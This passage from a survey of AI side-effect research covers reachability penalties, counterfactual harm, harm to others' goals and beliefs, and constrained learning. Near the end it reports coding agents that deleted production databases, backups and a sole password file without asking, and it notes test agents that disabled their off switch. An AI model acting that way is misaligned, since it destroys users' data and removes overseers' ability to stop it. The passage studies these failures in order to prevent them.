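Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, which doing nothing often isn't. If an agent takes over a moving car and does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by contrast, the baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. That makes sense for the colleague's muddy shoes, but it also means an agent gets no penalty for letting the pan burn.

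### Measuring what the agent has made impossible

The simplest measure of distance depends on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the highest E[γᴺ] any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

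Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, averages over all states s the amount of reachability that the agent has lost:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1 / |S|) Σ_s max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Suppose γ is 1 and the agent in the flat can undo everything except a broken vase. It can reach all 960 states from the baseline but only 480 after breaking the vase, so d is 0.5. In the test where a box blocks the agent's way, every push is irreversible, but pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside. Agents with relative reachability pushed the box aside under all three baselines, while agents with the unreachability measure always pushed it into the corner.

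However, the relative reachability penalty can also level off quickly. If the flat had many vases, each breakage would halve the number of states the agent could still reach. The first would add 0.5 to the penalty and the second 0.25. After ten, the total would be 0.999, so the eleventh would add almost nothing.

Attainable utility preservation uses rewards in place of states. The agent has a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not have anything to do with its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could earn on Rᵢ if it now takes action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the reward

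R(s, a) − (λ / n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards and λ is the weight of the penalty. If breaking a vase reduces the most the agent could earn on one of them from 10 to 6, that reward contributes 4 to the sum. Raising it from 6 to 10 also contributes 4, because the formula uses the absolute difference, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. An agent that puts out the burning pan may therefore incur a penalty for keeping options open that the fire would have removed. On the other hand, counting gains can discourage an agent from protecting itself. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues with inaction from the start as the baseline, agents that paid only for losses disabled their off switch, and agents that also paid for gains didn't.

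Turner and colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and it may destroy green patterns without affecting its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have ended up without the agent. They used a single auxiliary reward from a neural network trained to compress each of 100,000 random views of the game into one number. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

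| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | higher | 28% as many |
| Removing red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Building patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Building patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

They also trained an agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the second and third tasks, it caused fewer side effects than the agent with the auxiliary reward but earned less. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it wandered and usually earned nothing. As in the example of the muddy colleague, but on a larger scale, the agent was penalized for changes it could neither cause nor prevent.

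The results with the auxiliary reward vary more than the last row suggests. In a separate set of trials on the easy task, the same settings left just over half the side effects rather than 28%. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any single goal is enough to detect the damage.

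The future-tasks method makes the reason for preserving options explicit: the user may want something else done afterwards in the same place. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* draws possible future tasks i with probability F(i), each of which is to reach some state, and pays the agent an auxiliary reward proportional to

Σᵢ F(i) · E[ γ^Nᵢ ],

where Nᵢ is the number of steps that task i would take from the present state. With this reward alone, the agent took the sushi in every episode, because it can't use the dish in a future task once someone has eaten it.

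The remedy is to replace Nᵢ with the larger of Nᵢ and N′ᵢ, where N′ᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from the baseline state. Here, the baseline state is the result of following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task would take 5 steps from the baseline state. If the agent makes it take 10 steps, the task contributes 0.35 instead of 0.59. If the agent makes it quicker, the task still contributes 0.59. If the task is impossible from the baseline state, it contributes nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

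The paper therefore defines interference with the reward for the present task set to zero. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. In a deterministic world, no policy can earn more, because the larger of Nᵢ and N′ᵢ is always at least N′ᵢ. Each term of the auxiliary reward is then at most γ^N′ᵢ, which is what the baseline policy earns.

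The proof does not cover chance. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of coming in and knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it would have to compare its actions with what the visitor was going to do on this occasion, which it can look up only in a simulator. In a chaotic world, even a harmless movement may change the weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty may then stop the agent from acting at all, and suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories.

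The exact version of the method with a baseline caused no interference or side effects in any test it could run, including the sushi and box tests. It ran out of memory on the largest test, which had three boxes and three coins to collect. On that test, an approximate version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward.

### Fewer questions, more assumptions

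None of these methods needs a list of locked features or answers from the user, but each needs something else.

| Method | What the designer or agent has to supply |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | a baseline, a penalty weight, and the reachability of each state from every other |
| Attainable utility preservation | a do-nothing action, a penalty weight, and auxiliary rewards whose values the agent must learn |
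| Future tasks | a baseline policy, a weight for the auxiliary reward, and a probability for each future task |

They also give up the guarantee. Krakovna and colleagues do this deliberately, because an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward should outweigh the penalty for breaking one. But the same reward may also outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. The designer has to find a penalty weight low enough to allow the first and high enough to prevent the second. Lindner and colleagues warn that this range may be so narrow that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps misses it, and the agent goes straight from doing nothing to doing damage. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

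Above all, they lose the user's opinion. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A user who could lock the poison and free the oxygen would prevent this. The two approaches could work together, since Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask for feedback. But neither can protect something that the state description leaves out.

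### When the same outcome is and isn't a harm

Baselines suggest that the harm in an outcome may depend on what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn it into a formula. Let a be the agent's action, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility. Let ā be a default action, such as giving no treatment, and y* an outcome that it might have had in the same case. The harm is

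h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(y* under ā | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Assuming that each treatment works equally well whether or not the patient would have recovered anyway, the results for 1,000 patients are as follows:

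| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 200 | 200 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so each treatment has a net effect of 0.3. An agent that subtracts λh from the patient's utility chooses treatment 1 for any positive λ. Richens and colleagues say doctors choose it too.

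An avoid set can't express this preference. If it contains the states in which the patient is dead, it rules out both treatments, and giving no treatment as well. If the agent may enter it with a probability of up to 0.2, both treatments are acceptable. A designer could add a feature to the state for "would have lived untreated", as with an agent's history, but unlike that history, nobody can observe this feature in a patient who received treatment. In trials, half of the patients survive untreated and 20% die under either treatment, so the harm of each treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. To distinguish the treatments, the agent needs a causal model of why patients die.

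Richens and colleagues prove a more general result. If an objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, then under mild conditions some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent cause needless harm. Suppose a designer subtracts an extra 0.5 for each death after treatment 2. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent chooses well. If new versions of the drugs swap their effects, the scores stay the same and the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now the one that kills. The theorem covers only objectives, but a prohibition on death after treatment 2 would fail in the same way.

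For the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues estimated that a dose below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) measures harm from programs that give an expert a shortlist of answers. Harm occurs when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the program. The method looks for settings that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses.

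Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to the use of a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero even though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead use a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action is harmful if the outcome is below this level and choosing that action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. If the patient's utility is 0.6 with the illness and 0.2 after the reaction, and the default is 0.6, prescribing the drug was harmful.

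Richens and colleagues can reply that they recommend different defaults for different questions. To measure the harm a medicine does, they compare it with a placebo, which here gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. To find out whether a doctor was negligent, they compare the decision with standard practice, which gives 0. Both answers seem right, but the reply works only if someone knows which question to ask. Beckers and colleagues have a similar difficulty, since they offer no general way to choose the default utility.

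The two definitions also differ on harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the agent smashes the vase on the conveyor belt just before it would have fallen. The vase ends up broken either way, so the simple formula gives no harm, and an agent whose baseline is inaction from the start could destroy, without penalty, anything that was about to be destroyed. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the fall did not break this vase. Without the blow, the vase would then have been whole, so the blow caused the damage. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a version of their formula that counts only some of an action's effects, though Beckers and colleagues object that it has no rule for choosing which ones.

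Whether harm counts as "strict" also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If those are the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm in terms of the agent's own internal model, so a car whose model lacked the alert would not take Bob's alternative into account.

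Whether an agent causes harm by doing nothing depends almost entirely on the default action. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, taking the default action never causes harm. If the default is inaction, a cleaning agent that walks past the burning pan does no harm, however far the fire spreads. If the user bought the agent to watch the stove, the default is to put the fire out, and walking past is harmful. In a similar example from Richens and colleagues, Alice doesn't harm Bob by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, but she does if she is a shop assistant and he has already paid for them. The pan and the clubs look the same in either case, so an agent can't tell from the state what it was supposed to do.

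## Harm to other people's options and beliefs

The fifth premise is that the list of locked features covers everyone the agent affects, not just the user. Suppose the user and a neighbour share a toolbox. The agent asks whether it can move the screwdriver, and the user, who has no other use for it, honestly says yes. The agent then puts up a shelf for the user and, as in the example from Klassen and colleagues, finishes with the screwdriver still in its gripper. The neighbour can't repair her bicycle without it.

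Zhang and colleagues' agent leaves unknown features alone no matter who cares about them, so it protects even people it has no information about, such as the user's neighbour. When the user permits the agent to change a feature, everyone loses that protection for that feature.

Methods that preserve the agent's own options, such as attainable utility preservation, may not help the neighbour either, because the agent can still use the screwdriver it is holding. Klassen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a shelf it can reach but shorter people can't.

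### Blocked goals and broken plans

Klassen and colleagues therefore look at what other people can still do after the agent has finished. They call a changed feature that the goal didn't mention a *fluent side effect* ("fluent" is a planning term for such features), and they add two classes that concern other people:

- A *goal side effect* occurs if someone could have reached a certain goal from the starting state, but can't reach it from the state in which the agent's plan ends.
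- A *policy side effect* occurs if someone could have reached a goal by following a certain policy, but that policy no longer works after the agent's plan.

If the agent has the only screwdriver, the neighbour can't repair her bicycle, which is a goal side effect. If there is another screwdriver in the cellar, she can still do the repair, but her plan to use the one in the toolbox fails, which is only a policy side effect. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have worked before.

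To compare plans, the agent needs a set H of pairs, each consisting of a goal G and someone i who may want to reach it. Every pair has a weight w. The score of a plan that ends in state s is

Σ w(G, i) over all pairs in H for which i can't reach G from s,

and the agent looks for the plan with the lowest score. Policy side effects have a similar score.

In the paper's main example, a robot truck in the Canadian wilderness has to reach a factory, but it leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to go to a tree or to some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three cells. The last plan in the table comes from an earlier version of the work, Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*.

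| The truck's plan | Goals blocked | Animals' plans broken |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the factory | tree, wood, fountain | all 3 |
| Clean cells for both animals | wood | 2 (wood, fountain) |
| Clean cells for the beaver only | fountain | 1 (fountain) |

In the second plan, the raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by the path it had planned. If all weights are 1, the two cleaning plans have the same score for goals. The third plan, which leaves the raccoon with nothing, has the better score for policies.

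### Planning on behalf of the animals

Klassen and colleagues find these plans by compilation, which means translating the problem into one that an existing planner can solve. In the translated problem, some actions have a cost, and the planner looks for the cheapest plan. For goal side effects, the plan has four parts:

1. The truck drives to the factory, cleaning cells on the way if it likes.
2. A special action saves a copy of the resulting state.
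3. The planner takes the part of an animal and tries to reach one of its goals. If it succeeds, it can tick the goal off for free. If not, it has to cross the goal off, which costs as much as the goal's weight.
4. Another special action restores the saved state, and the planner moves on to the next goal until it has dealt with all of them.

The plan with the lowest penalty therefore starts with the truck's best route, and in this example its penalty is 1. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the translation always gives the right answer. For fluent side effects, the planner only has to compare each feature with its starting value and add a penalty of 1 for each change. For policy side effects, it works backwards through each animal's plan to find the conditions under which the remaining steps would still succeed.

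They tested the method on the wildlife problem and on nine others, in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles that nobody can stand on afterwards, or hoists store crates. The table adds up the results for the ten problems. (Two further tests only added irrelevant objects to one of them.)

| What the planner minimised | Features changed | Plans broken, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 |
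|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own task | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent side effects | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy side effects | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goal side effects | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer features did little to help other people reach their goals. In the wildlife problem, the planner changed 13 features instead of 17 but still blocked all three goals. In one of the painting problems, it changed two features instead of six and blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable.

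There is less evidence for minimising goal side effects, because ordinary planning blocked a goal in only three of the ten problems. Preserving goals was also slow, taking between 14 and 97 seconds, not counting the translation, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

### Rewarding the agent for what others can achieve

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. The agent earns its usual reward r, multiplied by a weight α₁, at every step. At the step that ends its task in state s′, it also receives

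γ · α₂ · F(s′),

where F measures how well other people can do from s′. To calculate F, the agent uses a set of value functions V that the others might have, with a probability P(V) for each. V(s′) is the total reward that someone can expect if they start from s′. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

They compare three versions of F in a world where six agents take turns playing with a doll. Each agent enters at a different place and aims to reach the doll by a short path.

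| F(s′) | Where the first agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Expected value: Σ P(V) · V(s′) | as close as possible to most of them |
| Worst case: min V(s′) | where the one farthest away has the shortest walk |
| No credit for improvements: Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ) | where it found the doll, because moving it would make one of them worse off |

The third version comes closest to avoiding negative side effects, but it doesn't rule them out. The limit applies to each value function, which may combine several people's interests. The agent could then harm one member of a household and offset the harm by helping another.

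Alamdari and colleagues used the expected value in a kitchen test. They compared their agent with one that had no extra reward and with one that considered only its own future tasks, which is a version of the future-tasks method without its baseline. Each cell gives the extra steps for the agent and then for the next cook.

| What would help the next cook | No extra reward | Own future tasks | Others' future tasks |
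|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting the fridge | 0, can't cook | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Disinfecting the kitchen, because the next cook has an allergy | 0, can't cook | 1, can't cook | 2, 0 |
| Putting the salt on a shelf that a shorter cook can easily reach | 0, can't cook | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Turning on the oven early | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The agent that considered only its own future tasks cleaned the kitchen but didn't disinfect it, because the agent had no allergy itself. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) earlier proposed an agent that projects some of its own rewards onto others, and that agent would probably make the same mistake.

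Alamdari and colleagues designed these cases to illustrate their method, and their agent knew exactly what the next cook wanted. That knowledge matters most for the oven, which nobody had asked the agent to turn on. If the next cook had wanted a salad, the hot oven would have been a new side effect.

The method also counts only what happens after the agent finishes. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that carries a tool around for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it. The paper suggests also giving the agent a share of the rewards that others receive while it works.

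### What other people know

Someone can also lose an option by not knowing that they have it. After the second plan, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but only if it finds another path. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify. It may leave a person ignorant, as when someone changes a user's password without telling the user, or leave them with a false belief, such as that there is still cake in the fridge. Even a true belief can lead to harm. If an assistant tells Bob during a pandemic that the mall is open, he may go there and get infected.

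The main example is a kitchen with two closed cupboards, one in the corner that holds utensils and one on the right that holds dishes. The agent needs both to prepare a meal, and it finishes fastest by putting everything in the corner cupboard. A woman then comes in for the dishes, looks on the right and finds nothing. Searching the other cupboard takes her 7 extra steps. If she only checks one cupboard, she can't complete her task.

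Her prospects now depend on both the state and what she has seen. Klassen and colleagues therefore replace V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is the history of her observations. If she had watched the agent move the dishes, the state would be the same, but she would go straight to the right cupboard.

With this reward, the agent spent 4 extra steps putting everything back where she expected it. An agent that assumed she could see into the cupboards put everything on the right, which would be more convenient for someone who knew it was there. As a result, she needed an extra step when she came for the utensils. In two other tests, the agent avoided knocking over a "wet floor" sign and shut a cupboard so that she wouldn't find and eat expired food. The researchers wrote her possible policies by hand, so the agent didn't have to work out how she would behave.

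In these tests, an avoid set would have worked just as well. If the dishes, utensils, sign and cupboard door had all been revertible features, the agent would have had to leave them as it found them, and it would have needed no information about her beliefs.

But when the assistant tells Bob about the mall, only Bob's beliefs change. A designer could add a feature for his belief, but the agent can't observe it directly. Locking that feature could also be a mistake, because Bob's belief ought to change if the mall later closes. Klassen and colleagues point out a different gap in the reward with V(h, s′). It penalises a false belief, even one caused by a lie, only if the belief makes the person worse off by their own reward function.

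### An avoid set for the neighbour

Whether the neighbour can repair her bicycle depends only on the state in which the agent leaves the world, at least if she knows where everything is. Klassen and McIlraith express goal side effects as a distance between the final state s and the starting state s₀:

d(s, s₀) = the number of pairs in H for which i can't reach G from s.

A designer could forbid every final state in which d is above zero. This is an ordinary avoid set, and the linear program could enforce it. The agent would have to put the screwdriver back, even if the user didn't mind where it was.

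So avoid sets can cover harm to other people, but it is hard to know which states to put in them. The designer has to know what the neighbour may want to do, how tall she is, which rooms she has a key to and whether she has an allergy. For each possible final state, the designer also has to work out whether the neighbour could still reach her goals. The user can't supply this by answering questions about single features, unless they know the neighbour's plans.

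The set can apply only at the end. The truck puts oil on each cell before cleaning it, so even the best plan blocks the animals' paths for a while. As with a revertible door, this is safe only if nobody needs the paths in the meantime.

The wildlife example also has no plan that stays out of this set. According to Klassen and McIlraith, the truck would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals reachable, and it can clean only three. An agent with a hard constraint would therefore stay where it is and report that it can't do the task. That may be right if the delivery can wait. If the delivery can't wait, someone has to decide which animal loses a goal, and an avoid set doesn't rank the states it forbids.

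### Whose goals count

The weights do rank them, but Klassen and colleagues suggest that a weight could be either the probability that someone will pursue a goal next or the importance of keeping that goal available. Suppose the agent has to leave a box in front of either a pantry or a fire exit. The next person has a 30% chance of wanting the pantry and a 0.1% chance of needing the exit. If the weights are these probabilities, the agent blocks the fire exit.

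The result also depends on how the designer weights the goals. If each goal has a weight of 1, the beaver has twice as much influence as the raccoon because it has two goals. If each animal has a total weight of 1, the beaver's goals get ½ each. Cleaning for both animals then scores ½ and cleaning only for the beaver scores 1, so the raccoon keeps its fountain.

Alamdari and colleagues show how weights affect behaviour with an example in which a mail room needs a key. The agent can leave the key in a nearby room that 40% of the others can enter, a second room that 80% can enter, or a distant common area open to all. It chose the nearby room when the weight α₂ was 1, the second room at 5, and the common area at 25. At a weight of 5, giving the last 20% access to the key is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1 step, so the agent leaves them without it. A rule against locking anyone out would make the agent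 use the common area, however far away it was.

Giving more weight to other agents doesn't always produce better results. In one test, where agents needed a shared key to make boxes, a small α₂ was enough for the first agent to return the key with little or no loss of reward. With a large α₂, it also carried materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two fell. In another test, an agent could walk through someone's garden, which would reduce the owner's reward by 20. The agent walked through when it gave the owner a weight of 0 and went around when the weight was 1. When the weight was 10, it built a fence that reduced its own reward by 50 and forced a third agent to take a longer route.

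These weights have no fixed meaning, because different people's rewards may be on different scales. If the owner's loss were recorded as 200 instead of 20, a weight of 1 would have the same effect as a weight of 10 did before. Alamdari and colleagues list this among the limits of their method and call it "a classic philosophical problem". They also mention considering only the person who would be worst off, but finding that person also requires comparing different people's rewards.

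Some options may not deserve protection. A deer may want to eat garden vegetables, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving that option a negative weight so that the agent has a reason to build a fence. They warn that someone could use negative weights to harm people on purpose. Leaving people out of H can also harm them. Klassen and colleagues note that an agent may disrupt goals outside H to preserve those inside it. For example, if the designer had left the raccoon out of H, the truck could clean up for the beaver and get a perfect score.

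Improving the calculation can't settle who belongs in H. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) extends the work of Alamdari and colleagues and proposes that agents should contribute to the social welfare of the whole group. This leaves open who belongs to the group and how to measure its welfare. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) examines what social conditions make a rule for combining people's views legitimate, rather than proposing another rule.

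A designer could avoid weights by asking everyone affected and locking every feature that anyone wants left alone. But if each of ten people independently has a 90% chance of allowing a given change, there is only a 35% chance that all ten would allow it. The agent would take more detours and have to question ten people instead of one. The rule also favours the status quo. If one person wants a window open and another wants it shut, the agent has to leave it as it found it.

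## Whether the agent stays out of the forbidden states

The last of the six premises is that the agent that actually runs stays out of the avoid set. Suppose the user has rightly locked the vase in the hall and the agent's model includes the vase. The designer can enforce the lock by prohibiting the agent from breaking the vase, limiting how often it does so on average, subtracting a penalty when it does, or telling it in words to leave the vase alone.

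### A prohibition, a limit and a price

Suppose the agent crosses the hall 1,000 times, and the user replaces the vase whenever it breaks. On each crossing, the agent can take a shortcut past the vase, which saves 2 steps but risks knocking it over, or a detour without that risk. Under the linear program of Zhang and colleagues, the agent always takes the detour.

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) sets a limit instead. As Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) explain in *AlwaysSafe*, each action has a cost C(s, a) as well as a reward R(s, a), and over a fixed number of steps the agent has to

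maximise E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ĉ.

Let the cost of an action be the probability that it breaks the vase. Then ĉ is the average number of vases the agent is allowed to break per trip. If ĉ is 0.01, an agent that uses its whole allowance breaks about ten vases in 1,000 trips. If ĉ is 0, the limit becomes a prohibition again, because costs can't be negative. Costs aren't discounted here, so a late breakage counts as much as an early one.

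With a penalty of 50 per vase, the agent takes the shortcut whenever the risk of breaking a vase is below 4%, because the expected penalty is then less than 2, the number of steps the shortcut saves. The table gives the average number of vases broken in 1,000 trips.

| Risk on the shortcut | Prohibition | Limit of 0.01 per trip | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3% | 0 | 10 | 30 |
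| 5% | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At a risk of 3%, the agent with the limit takes the shortcut on a third of its trips, while the agent with the penalty takes it every time. At 5%, the penalty works better than the limit. The expected penalty now outweighs the benefit of the shortcut, so the agent with the penalty avoids it, but the agent with the limit still takes it on a fifth of its trips, using up its allowance. A designer who sets a penalty therefore can't predict the damage without knowing the risks. A limit caps only the average damage, so it treats one broken vase in every hundred trips the same as ten broken vases on one trip in a thousand. Simão and colleagues mention later methods that constrain the worst outcomes instead of the mean.

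The prohibition does best in this table because the detour is perfectly safe. If every action carried a tiny risk of entering the avoid set, the linear program would have no solution. The designer could then ask for the policy with the smallest chance of entering the avoid set, and choose the quickest if several tie. The agent would have a policy to follow, but it might spend an hour on a detour that reduces the risk from two in a million to one in a million.

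### A wrong zero

These figures assume that the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose the shortcut really has a 3% risk, but the model's estimate is zero. The agent then takes the shortcut on every trip under all three methods, and it breaks about 30 vases with or without the prohibition.

A designer can easily make this mistake. If the agent passes the vase 100 times without breaking it, the designer may set the risk to zero, but a true risk of nearly 3% would produce the same record one time in twenty. If the vase had broken once, the designer would have set the risk to 1%, and the linear program would have ruled out the shortcut that the agent now always takes. The designer would need about 3,000 passes without a break to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%. No number of passes can prove that the risk is zero, but if the designer gives every untested danger a small probability,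 the agent may have no permitted policy.

Small errors in the model do limited damage if the run is short. Suppose that at each step, the agent has a probability of at most ε of reaching a state that the model treats as impossible. If the policy never enters the avoid set in the model, its real chance of doing so within H steps is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^H.

With ε at one in 10,000 and 100 steps, this is about 1%. Forbidding a state in a slightly wrong model may therefore guarantee no more than limiting the probability of entering it to 0.01 in a correct model. But the designer has to know ε to calculate this, and people rarely know how wrong their model is.

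### Respecting a limit while learning

A reinforcement learner has an even harder problem, because it must try its actions to learn what they do. Simão and colleagues developed AlwaysSafe for agents that must keep expected cost within a limit from the first episode. They assume someone gives the agent a correct model of the part of the world that matters for safety. The agent learns everything else, including the rewards.

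To find this part in a factored model, the designer starts with the features that the cost directly depends on, adds every feature that influences them, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. In the flat, the chance of breaking the vase might depend only on the vase and the agent's position. The designer then needs a correct model of 60 × 2 = 120 states instead of all 960. If the cat can also knock over the vase, and the study door determines where the cat can go, the designer has to include the cat and the door, which raises the number to 480 states.

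AlwaysSafe combines this partial model with an interval for each transition probability the agent has to learn. The intervals shrink as the agent gathers data. Together they define a set of possible models, which contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses.

A household version of the paper's small example illustrates the method. A hall is cluttered with probability p and otherwise clear. The agent can push through, which has a cost of 1, or go gently, which has a cost of 0. It earns a reward of 1 only for pushing through a cluttered hall or going gently through a clear one. The partial model leaves out the clutter because it doesn't affect the cost. Suppose ĉ is 0.1 and p is 0.9, but the agent knows only that p lies between 0.8 and 1.

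| Policy | Pushes through a cluttered hall | Pushes through a clear hall | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 12.5% of the time | never | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| Ignores clutter | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Checked against the worst case | 10% | never | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Best possible if p is known | 11.1% | never | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The optimistic policy assumes the most favourable value, p = 0.8. Optimism is useful in ordinary reinforcement learning because it encourages the agent to explore, but here it takes the agent over its limit. The policy that ignores clutter relies only on the partial model, so it respects the limit whatever p is, but it uses some of its allowance on pushing through a clear hall, where pushing earns nothing.

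The best version of AlwaysSafe achieves the result in the middle row. It computes an optimistic policy, then that policy's highest expected cost under any of the possible models. If that cost is above ĉ, the agent plans again with a lower limit, repeating this until the policy passes the check. If the limit becomes so low that no policy can meet it, then in that episode the agent uses the policy based on the partial model. As the interval around p shrinks, the checked policy approaches the best one.

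Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy the agent uses during learning has an expected cost above the limit ĉ. The name AlwaysSafe is a little misleading, because an agent with a limit of 0.01 can break ten vases in 1,000 episodes without exceeding it. If ĉ is zero and the partial model is right, the policy based on that model would enforce a real lock from the start.

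AlwaysSafe respected the limit in all three small simulated environments used to test it, with results averaged over 100 runs. An earlier optimistic algorithm without the partial model exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes in a task where an agent walks near a cliff. In the other two tasks, only the version of AlwaysSafe that repeatedly lowers its limit learned the best policy. A simpler version checks the optimistic policy once and falls back on the partial model if the check fails. It didn't reach the best reward because the best policy in such tasks goes right up to the limit, so even slight uncertainty makes it fail the check.

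AlwaysSafe also lost less reward than the earlier algorithm in the cliff task, but the comparison was uneven. The cost in that task depended on every feature, so AlwaysSafe's "partial" model contained the complete rules of movement, which the earlier algorithm had to learn.

The method therefore protects the agent against errors in what it learns, but not against errors in what the designer gives it. If the designer forgot that the cat can knock over the vase, the proof wouldn't apply. Simão and colleagues expect AlwaysSafe to remain useful when the partial model isn't fully known, but leave approximate models to future work.

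### Instructions in words

Agents built on language models usually have no transition function or cost function that a designer could constrain. If a user writes "don't change the production database" (the one a business runs on), whether the agent complies depends on how well its training taught it to follow such instructions. Training can make a forbidden action unlikely, but it doesn't rule it out.

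*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases of serious damage. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on a Claude model, erased PocketOS's production database and the backups stored on the same volume without asking anyone to confirm the deletion. Jer Crane, who reported the incident, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

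Qu and colleagues tested how often agents go too far and how much a written limit helps, which single incidents can't establish. They gave agents harmless requests in folders that also contained things the agent had no reason to touch. They call a run overeager if the agent changes something outside the scope of the request or reads certain sensitive files without authorization. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the settings file.

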